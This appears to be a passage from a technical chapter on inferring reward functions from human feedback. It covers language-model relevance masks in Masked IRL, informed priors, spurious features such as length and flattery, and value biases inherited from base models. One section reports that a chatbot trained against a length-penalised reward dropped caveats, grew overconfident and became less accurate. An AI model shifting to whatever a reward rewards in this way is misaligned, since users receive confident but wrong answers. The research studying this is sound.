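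On human comparisons of chatbot answers, spreading the gaze estimates raised accuracy from 68.4% to 74.7% in one setting and by about 2 to 6 percentage points in three others. The baseline already used the gaze estimates without spreading them, so these gains don't measure how much gaze helps compared with text alone. The estimates came from a model of how people typically read, so they can't show whether a particular rater skipped the sentence with the wrong dose.

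## Telling the learner which features matter

A person guides a robot arm by hand to teach it to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The path curves around a laptop, which also brings the mug closer to someone sitting nearby. The teacher may want to protect the laptop, keep the coffee within the other person's reach, or both. A learner that sees only the path could even infer that the teacher likes curves. All of these reward functions predict the demonstration, but they predict different paths if someone moves the laptop.

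A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the feedback that appears in the training data but does not reflect what the teacher values. If the teacher cares only about the laptop, the link between the feedback and closeness to the other person is spurious, because it depended on where the laptop stood. Demonstrations with the objects rearranged would break the link, but guiding an arm by hand is slow. A sparsity prior would favour explanations that use one feature over those that use two, but would not indicate which one. The teacher could identify the right feature by saying "Stay away from the laptop."

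### From an instruction to a penalty

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) turns such instructions into a prior. Its learner describes each moment of a path with 19 numbers. Three give the position of the robot's hand, nine give its rotation, and seven give the positions of the person and the laptop and the height of the table. A neural network computes a reward from these numbers and the instruction, and the researchers fit the network to the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.

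For each demonstration, GPT-4o, a language model, also receives the instruction and a description of the 19 numbers. It returns a relevance mask, a list of 19 ones and zeros that marks which numbers matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the hand and the laptop and zeros everywhere else. The mask doesn't indicate whether the mug should be near the laptop or far from it, so the reward model still has to learn that from the demonstrations and the wording of the instruction.

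Training then adds a penalty:

total loss = IRL loss + λ × masking loss

masking loss = average over demonstrations of Σ over s, j of (1 − m_j) × |r(s with input j changed) − r(s)|

Here s runs over the moments of the path, j runs over the 19 inputs, and m_j is the mask's entry for input j. Each change adds a random number between 0 and 1 to a single input. The factor 1 − m_j is zero for relevant inputs, so changing them adds nothing to the loss. If the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant but changing it alters the reward, the loss goes up. The weight λ sets how much this loss counts compared with fitting the demonstrations.

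When the reward is a weighted sum of the inputs, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to input j changes the reward by half of |w_j| on average. The masking loss is therefore an L1 penalty, or equivalently a Laplace prior, but only on the weights of inputs that the language model marked as irrelevant. In the length-and-accuracy example, an arbitrary difference between two L1 penalties decided which feature got the credit, whereas here the difference comes from something the teacher said.

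### How much the masks saved

Hwang and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers whose preferences involved five features: the mug's tilt and its distances from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. A teacher could seek, avoid or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the one that ignores everything. They trained the reward model on 40 of these preferences, fine-tuned it on 30 others, and checked how often it picked the better of two paths it hadn't seen.

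Masked IRL's main baseline was an earlier method that gives the reward model the same instructions but no mask. Masked IRL matched or beat this baseline whether a preference depended on few features or many, and it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations on a physical robot arm, covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to select a path from a recorded set, then measured regret, the gap in true reward between that path and the best one available. For preferences not seen in training, average regret was 59.4% lower than with the earlier method when the masks were perfect, and 44.8% lower when they came from the language model. The language model's masks therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement that perfect masks gave.

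These tests suited the method because the instructions named the features that mattered, and each feature corresponded to a few of the 19 inputs. No mask would help a teacher who cares about something the inputs don't record, such as how full the mug is.

### Why deleting the masked inputs fails

Hwang and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which sets the irrelevant inputs to zero and trains on the rest. It beat the method without masks when the masks were perfect, but it did poorly with the language model's masks, and the problem got worse as the number of demonstrations grew. They think deletion did poorly because it stops the reward model from learning about inputs that the mask wrongly excludes. If the laptop's position is missing, for example, no number of demonstrations can teach the robot to avoid the laptop.

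Suppose the mask wrongly marks distance from the person as irrelevant. The teacher compares pairs of paths that differ only by one unit of this distance, and picks the farther path nine times in ten. The penalty on this feature is 4 × |weight|.

| Comparisons | Predicted chance of picking the distant path, with penalty | With deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 70% | 50% |
| 100 | 86% | 50% |

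At the best fit, the predicted chance is 0.9 − 4/n, where n is the number of comparisons, with a minimum of 0.5. With ten or fewer comparisons, the evidence is too weak to move the weight away from zero. Beyond ten, the error shrinks steadily. Deleting a feature is equivalent to giving it an infinitely strong penalty, so no amount of evidence can make its weight nonzero.

In this calculation, the penalty stays fixed as evidence accumulates. The same is true of Masked IRL's formula, which sums the IRL loss over all demonstrations but averages the masking loss. A mask that is wrong in the same way for every demonstration would still do lasting harm if the demonstrations contained no evidence against it.

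### When the instruction is vague

People often say only "Stay away" or "Table". For these cases, Hwang and colleagues use a second language model, GPT-5, to clarify the instruction before the mask is made. They give it the instruction, the demonstrated path, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the shortest path passes close to the table but the demonstrated path stays well clear of it, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the table". When several readings fit, GPT-5 returns all of them.

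They tested this on six simple preferences, to approach or avoid the table, the laptop or the person. The right instruction was among the suggestions 76.4% of the time, and the language model rarely hedged, with an average of 1.12 suggestions per case. Clarification mostly improved the masks by removing inputs that didn't matter:

| Instruction | Share of inputs in the mask that mattered | Share of inputs that mattered in the mask |
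|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Dropping a relevant input from the mask does more harm than keeping an irrelevant one, because the learner then needs enough evidence to overcome the penalty on using that input. Keeping an irrelevant input leaves the learner no worse off than it would be without a penalty. Clarification did slight harm in this respect, lowering the share of relevant inputs in the mask from 91% to 88%.

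On new preferences, Masked IRL with clarified instructions picked the better path 21.4% more often than the method without masks did with vague instructions. This comparison changes both the masking and the instructions, and the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so it somewhat overstates the method's advantage. Clarification also relies on the same ambiguous demonstration, so if the path swung wide of both the table and the laptop, the language model can only list both.

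### A prior that knows what the teacher neglected

Masks separate the features that matter from those that don't, but a teacher may care about a feature and still demonstrate it badly. Someone who concentrates on keeping the mug upright and clear of the laptop may forget about the person sitting nearby and pass too close. A Boltzmann model would treat this as evidence that the teacher doesn't mind getting that close, or even likes it.

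In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) handle this case by following the demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks one. A standard method starts from the distribution over reward weights inferred from the demonstrations and chooses the pair of paths for which the person's answer should most reduce uncertainty. If the demonstrations were misleading about the person's preferences, the early questions go towards correcting that mistake.

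Their alternative sorts the features into three groups and gives each group a different prior. It uses their earlier method to detect neglected features from statistical patterns in the demonstrations, and a language model to identify irrelevant ones.

| Feature | Starting estimate of its weight | Confidence in that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The value inferred from the demonstrations | As high as the demonstrations justify |
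| Neglected | 0 | None: every value is equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | 0 | High, depending on the language model's votes |

The prior is a Gaussian, so confidence is measured by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. A neglected feature has a precision of zero. For an irrelevant one, the researchers ask the language model ten times whether the feature matters for the task. If most answers say it doesn't, its precision is the share of those answers multiplied by the median precision of the well-taught features. For example, if six of the ten answers say the feature doesn't matter, the prior pulls it towards zero with 60% of that median precision, but if only four do, there is no pull.

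The questions improve without any other change. Because the prior is flat only for neglected features, the most informative pairs of paths are those that differ in them.

### Twenty simulated cases and twelve people

The simulations used two scenes, one with a coffee cup and the other with a kitchen utensil near a stove. Each had four features that mattered and four distractors, such as an apple or a sponge. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, and covering every choice of neglected features took 20 cases across the two scenes. Merker and colleagues scored each method by the true reward of the paths it ranked highest. The informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the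 distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

Most of this improvement seems to come from discarding bad evidence. One version pulled only the irrelevant features towards zero and kept the demonstrations' misleading estimates for neglected features. It did better than the standard method but worse than the full prior.

In the user study, 12 participants answered ten questions for each of two coffee-carrying tasks under four conditions. Some conditions used the informed prior, and some added an explanation, a sentence that named the feature the robot was uncertain about and asked the participant to focus on it. The explanation was meant to direct the participant's attention, which can't be inferred from labels alone. The prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it most. Explanations also cut the reported workload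 from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale.

The study gives good evidence that an informed prior works with human answers when the prior is correct, but little evidence about whether it would be correct. The researchers supplied the true grouping of the features, a program gave the flawed demonstrations, and the participants followed four stated objectives instead of their own preferences. Not every participant liked the explanations. One wasn't sure how much to weigh the named feature against the others.

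The simulations support that worry. When the teacher had neglected only one feature, explanations improved the learned reward at first and then made it worse. The method limits the overall size of the weights, so as the neglected feature's weight grows, the others must shrink. Answers about a single feature contain no information about how to balance it against the rest.

### When a feature lands in the wrong group

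The harm from misclassifying a feature depends on the direction of the mistake. If the method treats a well-taught feature as neglected, it replaces a good estimate with a flat prior. Merker and colleagues observed this in the coffee scene, where height above the table sometimes ended up in the wrong group. The paths chosen before any questions were worse than they would have been with the correct grouping, and they stayed worse until the answers had replaced the lost information. The method can recover from this mistake because the flat prior leads it to ask about that feature.

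If the learner treats a neglected feature as well taught, it keeps the misleading estimate and the unjustified confidence in it, which is roughly where the standard method starts.

Marking a relevant feature as irrelevant looks worse than either, though the simulations couldn't measure this harm because every distractor had a true weight of zero. Suppose a bowl on the table is marked irrelevant, but the user wants the coffee kept away from it because it holds salad. The prior pulls the weight on the bowl towards zero, and its high confidence also makes questions about the bowl seem uninformative, so the robot rarely asks them. With explanations switched on, the method assumes that answers reflect only the neglected features, so even a choice made because of the bowl can't correct the weight, and the prior has nearly the same effect as deleting the feature.

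The prompt makes this mistake more likely for unusual preferences. Under its instructions, the language model judges whether a typical person would expect ignoring the feature to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and answers "irrelevant" when this is unclear. That is sensible for a sponge or a marker pen, but it makes the language model's idea of a typical person the starting point for every user. In Masked IRL, by contrast, the mask depends on what the particular user said.

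### Making text reward models ignore length and flattery

Chatbot reward models have the same problem with more features, since good answers tend to be longer, tidier and more confident than bad ones. Raters usually don't give instructions that developers could use to build a mask, so developers decide themselves which features shouldn't count.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while changing as little else as possible, then compared which answers people and reward models preferred. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. On average, a feature's presence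 correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward model's.

The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one answer used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. Raters may have chosen those answers for other reasons, but the reward models learned to reward the jargon too.

To correct this, the researchers took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, and had a language model add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the original winner beats this new version. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but not for every feature:

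| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Before the correction, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often. There was no excess to remove, so the correction pushed them past the human rate. With 100 pairs per feature, the two increases amount to four or five pairs each, so they could partly be chance. But there is also reason to expect overshooting, because the new pairs add the feature only to losing answers, which teaches the reward model that the feature is bad. The masking loss in Masked IRL instead teaches that the feature makes no difference. To teach that with added pairs, some would need to add the feature to the winning answer.

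*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a method closer to the masking loss. It adds a regularizer meant to stop spurious features such as length from affecting the reward. With a stronger regularizer, the reward models ranked shorter answers higher. The experiments tried a range of strengths, but a person still has to decide which strength is right.

### Correcting a reward model after training

A developer can also edit the model after training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features that make a reward model's rankings inconsistent. The researchers took pairs of answers that the model ranked correctly and reworded them in ways that, in their view, didn't change which answer was better. In one example, the correct answer gives the date the Declaration of Independence was signed, and the wrong one gives July 4. The model's ranking reversed when the researchers added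 a warning to the correct answer and a sentence praising the wrong one as helpful and safe.

They then passed the model's internal activity through a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents it as many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features changed strongly when the text was reworded. In one Llama-based reward model, a classifier using these features could tell paraphrased pairs from originals 94.6% of the time on a harmlessness dataset. A classifier using the raw activity was right 50.9% of the time, which is about chance.

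One of their remedies suppresses the suspicious features, and the other learns a correction to the final score. Both were tested on pairs whose ranking the rewording had reversed, so a model without a remedy would get none of them right. For the same Llama-based model, the learned correction restored the right ranking in 81.3% of the pairs with added sentences but only 20.5% of the paraphrased ones, and it preserved at least 93.8% of the original rankings. Suppression did more harm, lowering a Qwen-based model's accuracy on a general test of reward models from 83.0% to below 60%.

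Deleting features raises the same problem here as it did for the robot, because a feature that misleads the model on reworded pairs may be useful elsewhere. The test also depends on the researchers' judgement about what is irrelevant. For example, a reader could reasonably trust an answer less after seeing a warning that it may be misleading.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) removed features more selectively. The researchers averaged a reward model's internal activity over long correct answers and over short correct answers to the same questions, and took the difference as the direction that represents length. Removing the activity along that direction reduced the length bias without a significant loss of accuracy on a general benchmark. The same method also worked for expressions of uncertainty, but not for flattery, which doesn't seem to lie along any one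 direction. *BiasReducer* (2026) automates more of this process by finding the superficial attributes that affect a reward model's scores on a given dataset and choosing how much to adjust for each. It raised scores on three tests of robustness to such attributes by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on average.

Fein and colleagues also found that earlier attempts to correct a bias towards long answers had left some reward models with the opposite bias. They gave reward models a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem alongside a correct one, which was either short or padded to about 477 words. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove that bias, were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was long.

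### When the correction removes a real preference

A length correction is harmless if people care about length only because it goes along with something else, such as detail, but it removes a real preference if they would still choose a longer or shorter answer with everything else equal. Ordinary comparisons can't separate these cases, just as the earlier 20 comparisons couldn't separate length from accuracy.

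Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the right length for a response depends on the question. Someone who asks for a simple explanation of a large topic may want several paragraphs, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy may want a sentence. They compared two length corrections that apply equally to every question with a reward model that scores quality and length separately and weights length according to the question.

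| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when they chose the shorter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Training data balanced by length | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Length score learned, then discarded | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The uniform corrections lowered overall accuracy by three or four percentage points, which suggests that they removed a real preference. They also more than doubled the errors in the middle column, but that is weaker evidence. Bu and colleagues split the data by which answer people had chosen, so any model that leans less towards long answers will make more errors where the long answer won and fewer where it lost. In further tests on two other datasets and two other base models, weighting length by question beat both uniform corrections,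 but it beat the uncorrected model in only one of the four.

Accuracy measures agreement with raters' choices, so it can't show conclusively whether a correction improved the reward model. A hurried rater may choose the longer answer without preferring length. A correction that brought the model closer to that rater's considered judgement would then lower its measured accuracy.

Stronger evidence comes from what people ask for. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset who rated 29,347 responses. Those who asked for shorter answers in written feedback, even when that feedback came from earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. This is hard to explain if length is only a stand-in for quality, so at least some people seem to have real and differing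 preferences about length.

Differences of this kind can make a harmful correction look perfect. Suppose half of users pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, and the other half pick it 27% of the time. A reward model that ignores length would correctly predict the overall rate of 50% but be wrong about every user. Differences between groups of raters can cause the same problem. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that raters in three datasets all favoured more verbose answers, but about twice as strongly in one dataset as in another, and that bold and italic text helped in one and made almost no difference in another. A correction tuned to one dataset's raters would be too strong or too weak for another's.

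### Pressure that moves to another feature

Even correcting for an irrelevant feature can backfire when a chatbot trains on the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the length penalty caused neither change. This is probably because a chatbot can shorten its answers by dropping caveats, and reward models already tend to score confident answers highly.

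An ordinary test of the reward model would have missed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction can succeed, move the pressure to another feature, or remove something useful, and get the same results on a fixed set of responses in all three cases, even if the evaluator knows each response's true reward. The outcome depends on which answers the chatbot moves towards during training, and a fixed set of responses can't show that. They also reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough to tell these outcomes apart.

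Their remedy is to train a chatbot on the corrected reward, or use that reward to choose among many of the chatbot's answers, and then measure the answers' quality and several features besides the corrected one. This can reveal that a length penalty has made answers overconfident. But it requires a measure of true quality and a list of features that shouldn't count, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that comparison data can't fully supply either.

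For length, pairs of responses that differ only in length would fill much of the gap, provided that developers keep each person's answers separate. Flattery is harder. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the flattering version about half the time, so a developer who trains a reward model to penalize flattery isn't correcting a mistake about what those people chose. The developer may be right that those people would be better off without flattery, but that is a normative assumption, like deciding that Nora's cake was a lapse and serving her fruit.

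## Starting from a pretrained language model

A chatbot's reward model starts as a language model that has already learned, from an enormous amount of text, to tell a joke from an insult and a proof from a guess. Developers therefore don't have to list every feature that separates a good answer from a bad one, which would be impossible. They train the model on perhaps 100,000 of raters' comparisons between answers. These cover a tiny fraction of the answers it will later score, and its scores for the rest depend heavily on what it learned in pretraining.

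### How one comparison reaches answers nobody rated

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what a single training step does to the score of a new answer. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. If training changes only the weights, one comparison changes the reward of a new response by:

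change = step size × (1 − p) × [h(new) · h(winner) − h(new) · h(loser)]

p is the probability that the model gave the rater's pick. The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products, so the result is large when the lists point in similar directions. A new response gains reward if its list is closer in direction to the winner's than to the loser's.

Suppose a model represents each response by two numbers, one for agreement and one for formality. A rater prefers "Yes, I agree", at (1, 0), to "No, I don't", at (−1, 0). The bracket for "That matches my own view", at (0.9, 0.3), is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so its reward rises, although it shares no words with the preferred response. For a formal but neutral response at (0, 1), the bracket is zero, so its reward doesn't change. If the model instead represented responses mainly by how polite they are, the same comparison would change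 the rewards of a different set of responses.

This is a prior in the Bayesian sense. If the weights have Gaussian priors with variance v, the rewards of two responses a and b have a prior covariance of v × h(a) · h(b). Before any feedback, the prior therefore favors reward functions that give similar rewards to responses with similar representations. Developers usually train the representation as well as the weights, but training starts from the pretrained representation, and comparisons of tax advice do little to change how a model represents love poems.

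### The base model enters twice

The chatbot that trains on the reward also starts from a language model. "Base model" covers that starting point too, whether or not the reward model was built on the same one. Developers usually train the chatbot to maximize:

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what the penalty is for. Without it, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring response every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With it, the best policy is:

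π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If the base model gave every response the same probability, the equation would reduce to the Boltzmann formula. Real training only approximates this policy. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β.

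Suppose someone asks for the greatest thing ever in one word, and the base model answers "Love" 60% of the time, "Freedom" 20% of the time and something else the remaining 20%. If the reward for "Freedom" is 1 higher than for every other answer and β is 1, the trained chatbot says "Love" 45% of the time and "Freedom" 40%. "Love" stays ahead because its log-probability under the base model was higher by log 3, or 1.1, which is more than the reward difference of 1. With β = 3, "Freedom" rises to 83%.

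Developers choose this penalty and can weaken it by raising β, which reduces the influence of the chatbot's base model. They can't weaken the prior inside the reward model this way, because raising β amplifies whatever the reward model inherited from its own base model. Suppose the raters were indifferent between all the answers, but the reward model inherited a reward for "Love" that is 1 too high. The chatbot then says "Love" 80% of the time when β is 1, and 97% of the time when β is 3.

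The formula also works in reverse:

r(x, y) = (1/β) × log [π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)] + a constant for each prompt

Any two language models therefore define a reward function, the one that would turn the first model into the second. DPO relies on this relationship.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that a language model trained only to predict the next token already contains a reward function. The proof treats the training text as demonstrations by near-optimal experts. Under that assumption, the model's score for each possible next token measures how good that choice is, including everything it leads to. Subtracting the value of what comes afterwards leaves the reward for the token itself. This is inverse reinforcement learning with every author in the training data as a demonstrator. Its human choice model, in which all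 those authors are near-optimal experts, is reasonable for a collection of careful solutions to mathematics problems, but much less so for the whole internet.

### Getting more out of few comparisons

Starting from a better pretrained model lets a reward model learn more from the same comparisons. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 language models on the same feedback data and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs of answers with a known winner. Replacing Meta's Llama 3 models, the most common choice, with the best alternative of similar size raised scores by 3% to 14%.

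A reward model's score also depends on how its base model was trained. A reward model built on the purely pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9%. One built on a version that had also learned to imitate example answers scored 84.2%, and on pairs about safety the score rose from 64.7% to 84.9%. Somebody chose those example answers, so part of this gain comes from human judgments that aren't in the comparison data.

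Training on comparisons can also damage what the base model knows. The new scoring layer starts with random weights, and early training steps based on those weights can distort the representation underneath. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, proposed a remedy called the Generalizable Reward Model, or GRM. It keeps the original output layer, which predicts text, next to the new one, which produces the score. Both use the same representation, and training minimizes:

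total loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

In the version that worked best, the text loss falls as the original layer gives the winning responses a higher probability. The representation has to stay useful for writing answers while it becomes useful for scoring them. The text loss is a regularizer based on the assumption that features useful for writing are also the ones that matter to raters.

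The table shows how often reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family picked the right answer. The last two columns give results on datasets unlike the training data. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

| Reward model | Training comparisons | Same dataset | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
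|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation frozen | 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary training | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| GRM | 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| Representation frozen | 400,000 | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| GRM | 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

On both unfamiliar datasets, GRM with 40,000 comparisons beat ordinary training with ten times as many. Training with a frozen representation did worst and barely improved with more data. The pretrained features had to adapt to the new task, and GRM's advantage came from limiting how much they changed.

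Yang and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 405 answers to each prompt. With Mistral 7B as the base model, the answers GRM chose reached a quality score of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for those chosen by a reward model trained the ordinary way. However, the scores came from another reward model built on Mistral 7B, so GRM may owe some of its lead to staying closer to a starting point it shared with that model. GRM also held up well when the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, but they reversed them at random, and raters' mistakes tend to be more systematic.

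Razin and colleagues provide more recent evidence that the representation makes the difference. They compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces, whose reward is the log-ratio of probabilities in the reversed formula above. Both kinds started from the same language models and trained on the same comparisons. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with some statement, and the winning answer always agreed. They wrote just four agreeing and four disagreeing answers for training, then tested both kinds of model on paraphrases.

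On the original wording, both the ordinary and the implicit reward models were right every time. On paraphrased answers to new prompts, the ordinary models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right 1.9% of the time, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of one opening word lowers the probability of its alternatives, including words that mean the same thing.

In a simplified case with one-word answers and a fixed representation, Razin and colleagues prove that training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two words that don't appear in the data. Training likewise never changed the gap between the weights in the length-and-accuracy example.

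One rival explanation is that implicit reward models do worse because they have to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than ordinary models did, yet never produced one.

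With realistic training data, ordinary reward models usually did better than implicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code. A good representation helps a reward model score familiar ideas accurately when they are put in new words, but it doesn't guarantee accurate scores for unfamiliar ideas.

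### "Love" and "Freedom"

The representation that lets a reward model generalize can also bring in values that no rater expressed. Researchers can look for these values by scoring every possible one-token answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search. It was inspired by the argument that if a mathematical function on a computer has only four billion possible inputs, it is reasonable to test them all. The vocabularies of Llama and Gemma share 85,517 tokens, which is a manageable number to score, but two-token answers would require scoring more than seven billion pairs.

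In the search, two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons gave different top answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was part of a pattern. They tested ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They also wrote 27 positive versions of the question by combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a one-word answer. Another 27 prompts asked about the worst thing.

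To measure values, the researchers used a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated for two broad kinds of human concern. These are agency, which covers individual goals (with words such as "success", "ability" and "freedom"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family" and "friendship"). The dictionary lists word stems, which the researchers expanded by hand into 963 words because automatic expansion would have turned "win" into "winter". For the 54 prompts, they scored only the nouns to save computing time.

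On positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On negative prompts, both differences reversed. This reversal rules out the explanation that each family gives certain words high scores regardless of the prompt.

The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them), were 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a d of 0.4 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower one 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a lot. Even the Llama-based reward models averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, at 3.67 versus 2.33. The Gemma-based ones averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

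The results were less consistent for a second dictionary, which covered moral concerns. On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based ones ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, only the difference for care reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst thing, so they may have more to do with the words than with values.

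Ten reward models are also a small sample, and the models in the two groups differed in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. This comparison alone can't show that the base model caused the difference.

### Following the difference back to pretraining

Christian and colleagues then looked at the language models that the reward models were built from. They measured how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer with each of the 82 dictionary nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The chat versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts, and so did the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

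They also used the reversed formula to ask which reward function would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain log-ratio is misleading here because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever use. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the log-ratio is 6.9, but nobody would notice the difference. The researchers therefore weighted it by the token's average probability in the two models:

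score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. The rare token's score shrinks to about 0.000003. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and compared it with the original. All ten words ranked highest.

In the comparison between Gemma and Llama, "Freedom" scored highest of all the shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. The search used no dictionary to steer it towards agency or communion, so the difference the researchers had been studying seems to be one of the largest between the two models, at least for this question. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model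 size.

### The same comparisons, different starting points

Existing reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and training settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Another used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset.

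In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models' rankings was widest at the start and narrowed during training. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and "marriages" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". The rankings stabilized about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

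The amount of data mattered more than its source. With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the difference between Llama and Gemma became much smaller. If the difference between these two base models were the only concern, a developer could reasonably conclude that enough data solves the problem.

Results from a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, undermine that conclusion. Reward models built on it favoured communion even more strongly than those built on Gemma. In the Skywork runs, the gap between them and the others did not shrink and may have grown. The gap also remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback.

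If two reward models trained on identical comparisons rank the same answers differently, at least one must be wrong about the raters' preferences. The experiments don't show which, because nobody asked the raters whether they valued love or freedom more. Most of the comparisons were probably about other things, such as whether an explanation was clear or some code worked. If so, they resemble the 20 comparisons that could not separate length from accuracy, and collecting more of them would help little. Comparisons that set agency directly against communion might close the gap between the models with far less data, though Christian and colleagues didn't try this.

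The most surprising gap is between two GRM reward models that Yang and colleagues released, one based on Gemma and one on Llama. Both were trained on 632,000 comparisons and then on the Skywork data, but Christian and colleagues found that they still differed strikingly in agency and communion.

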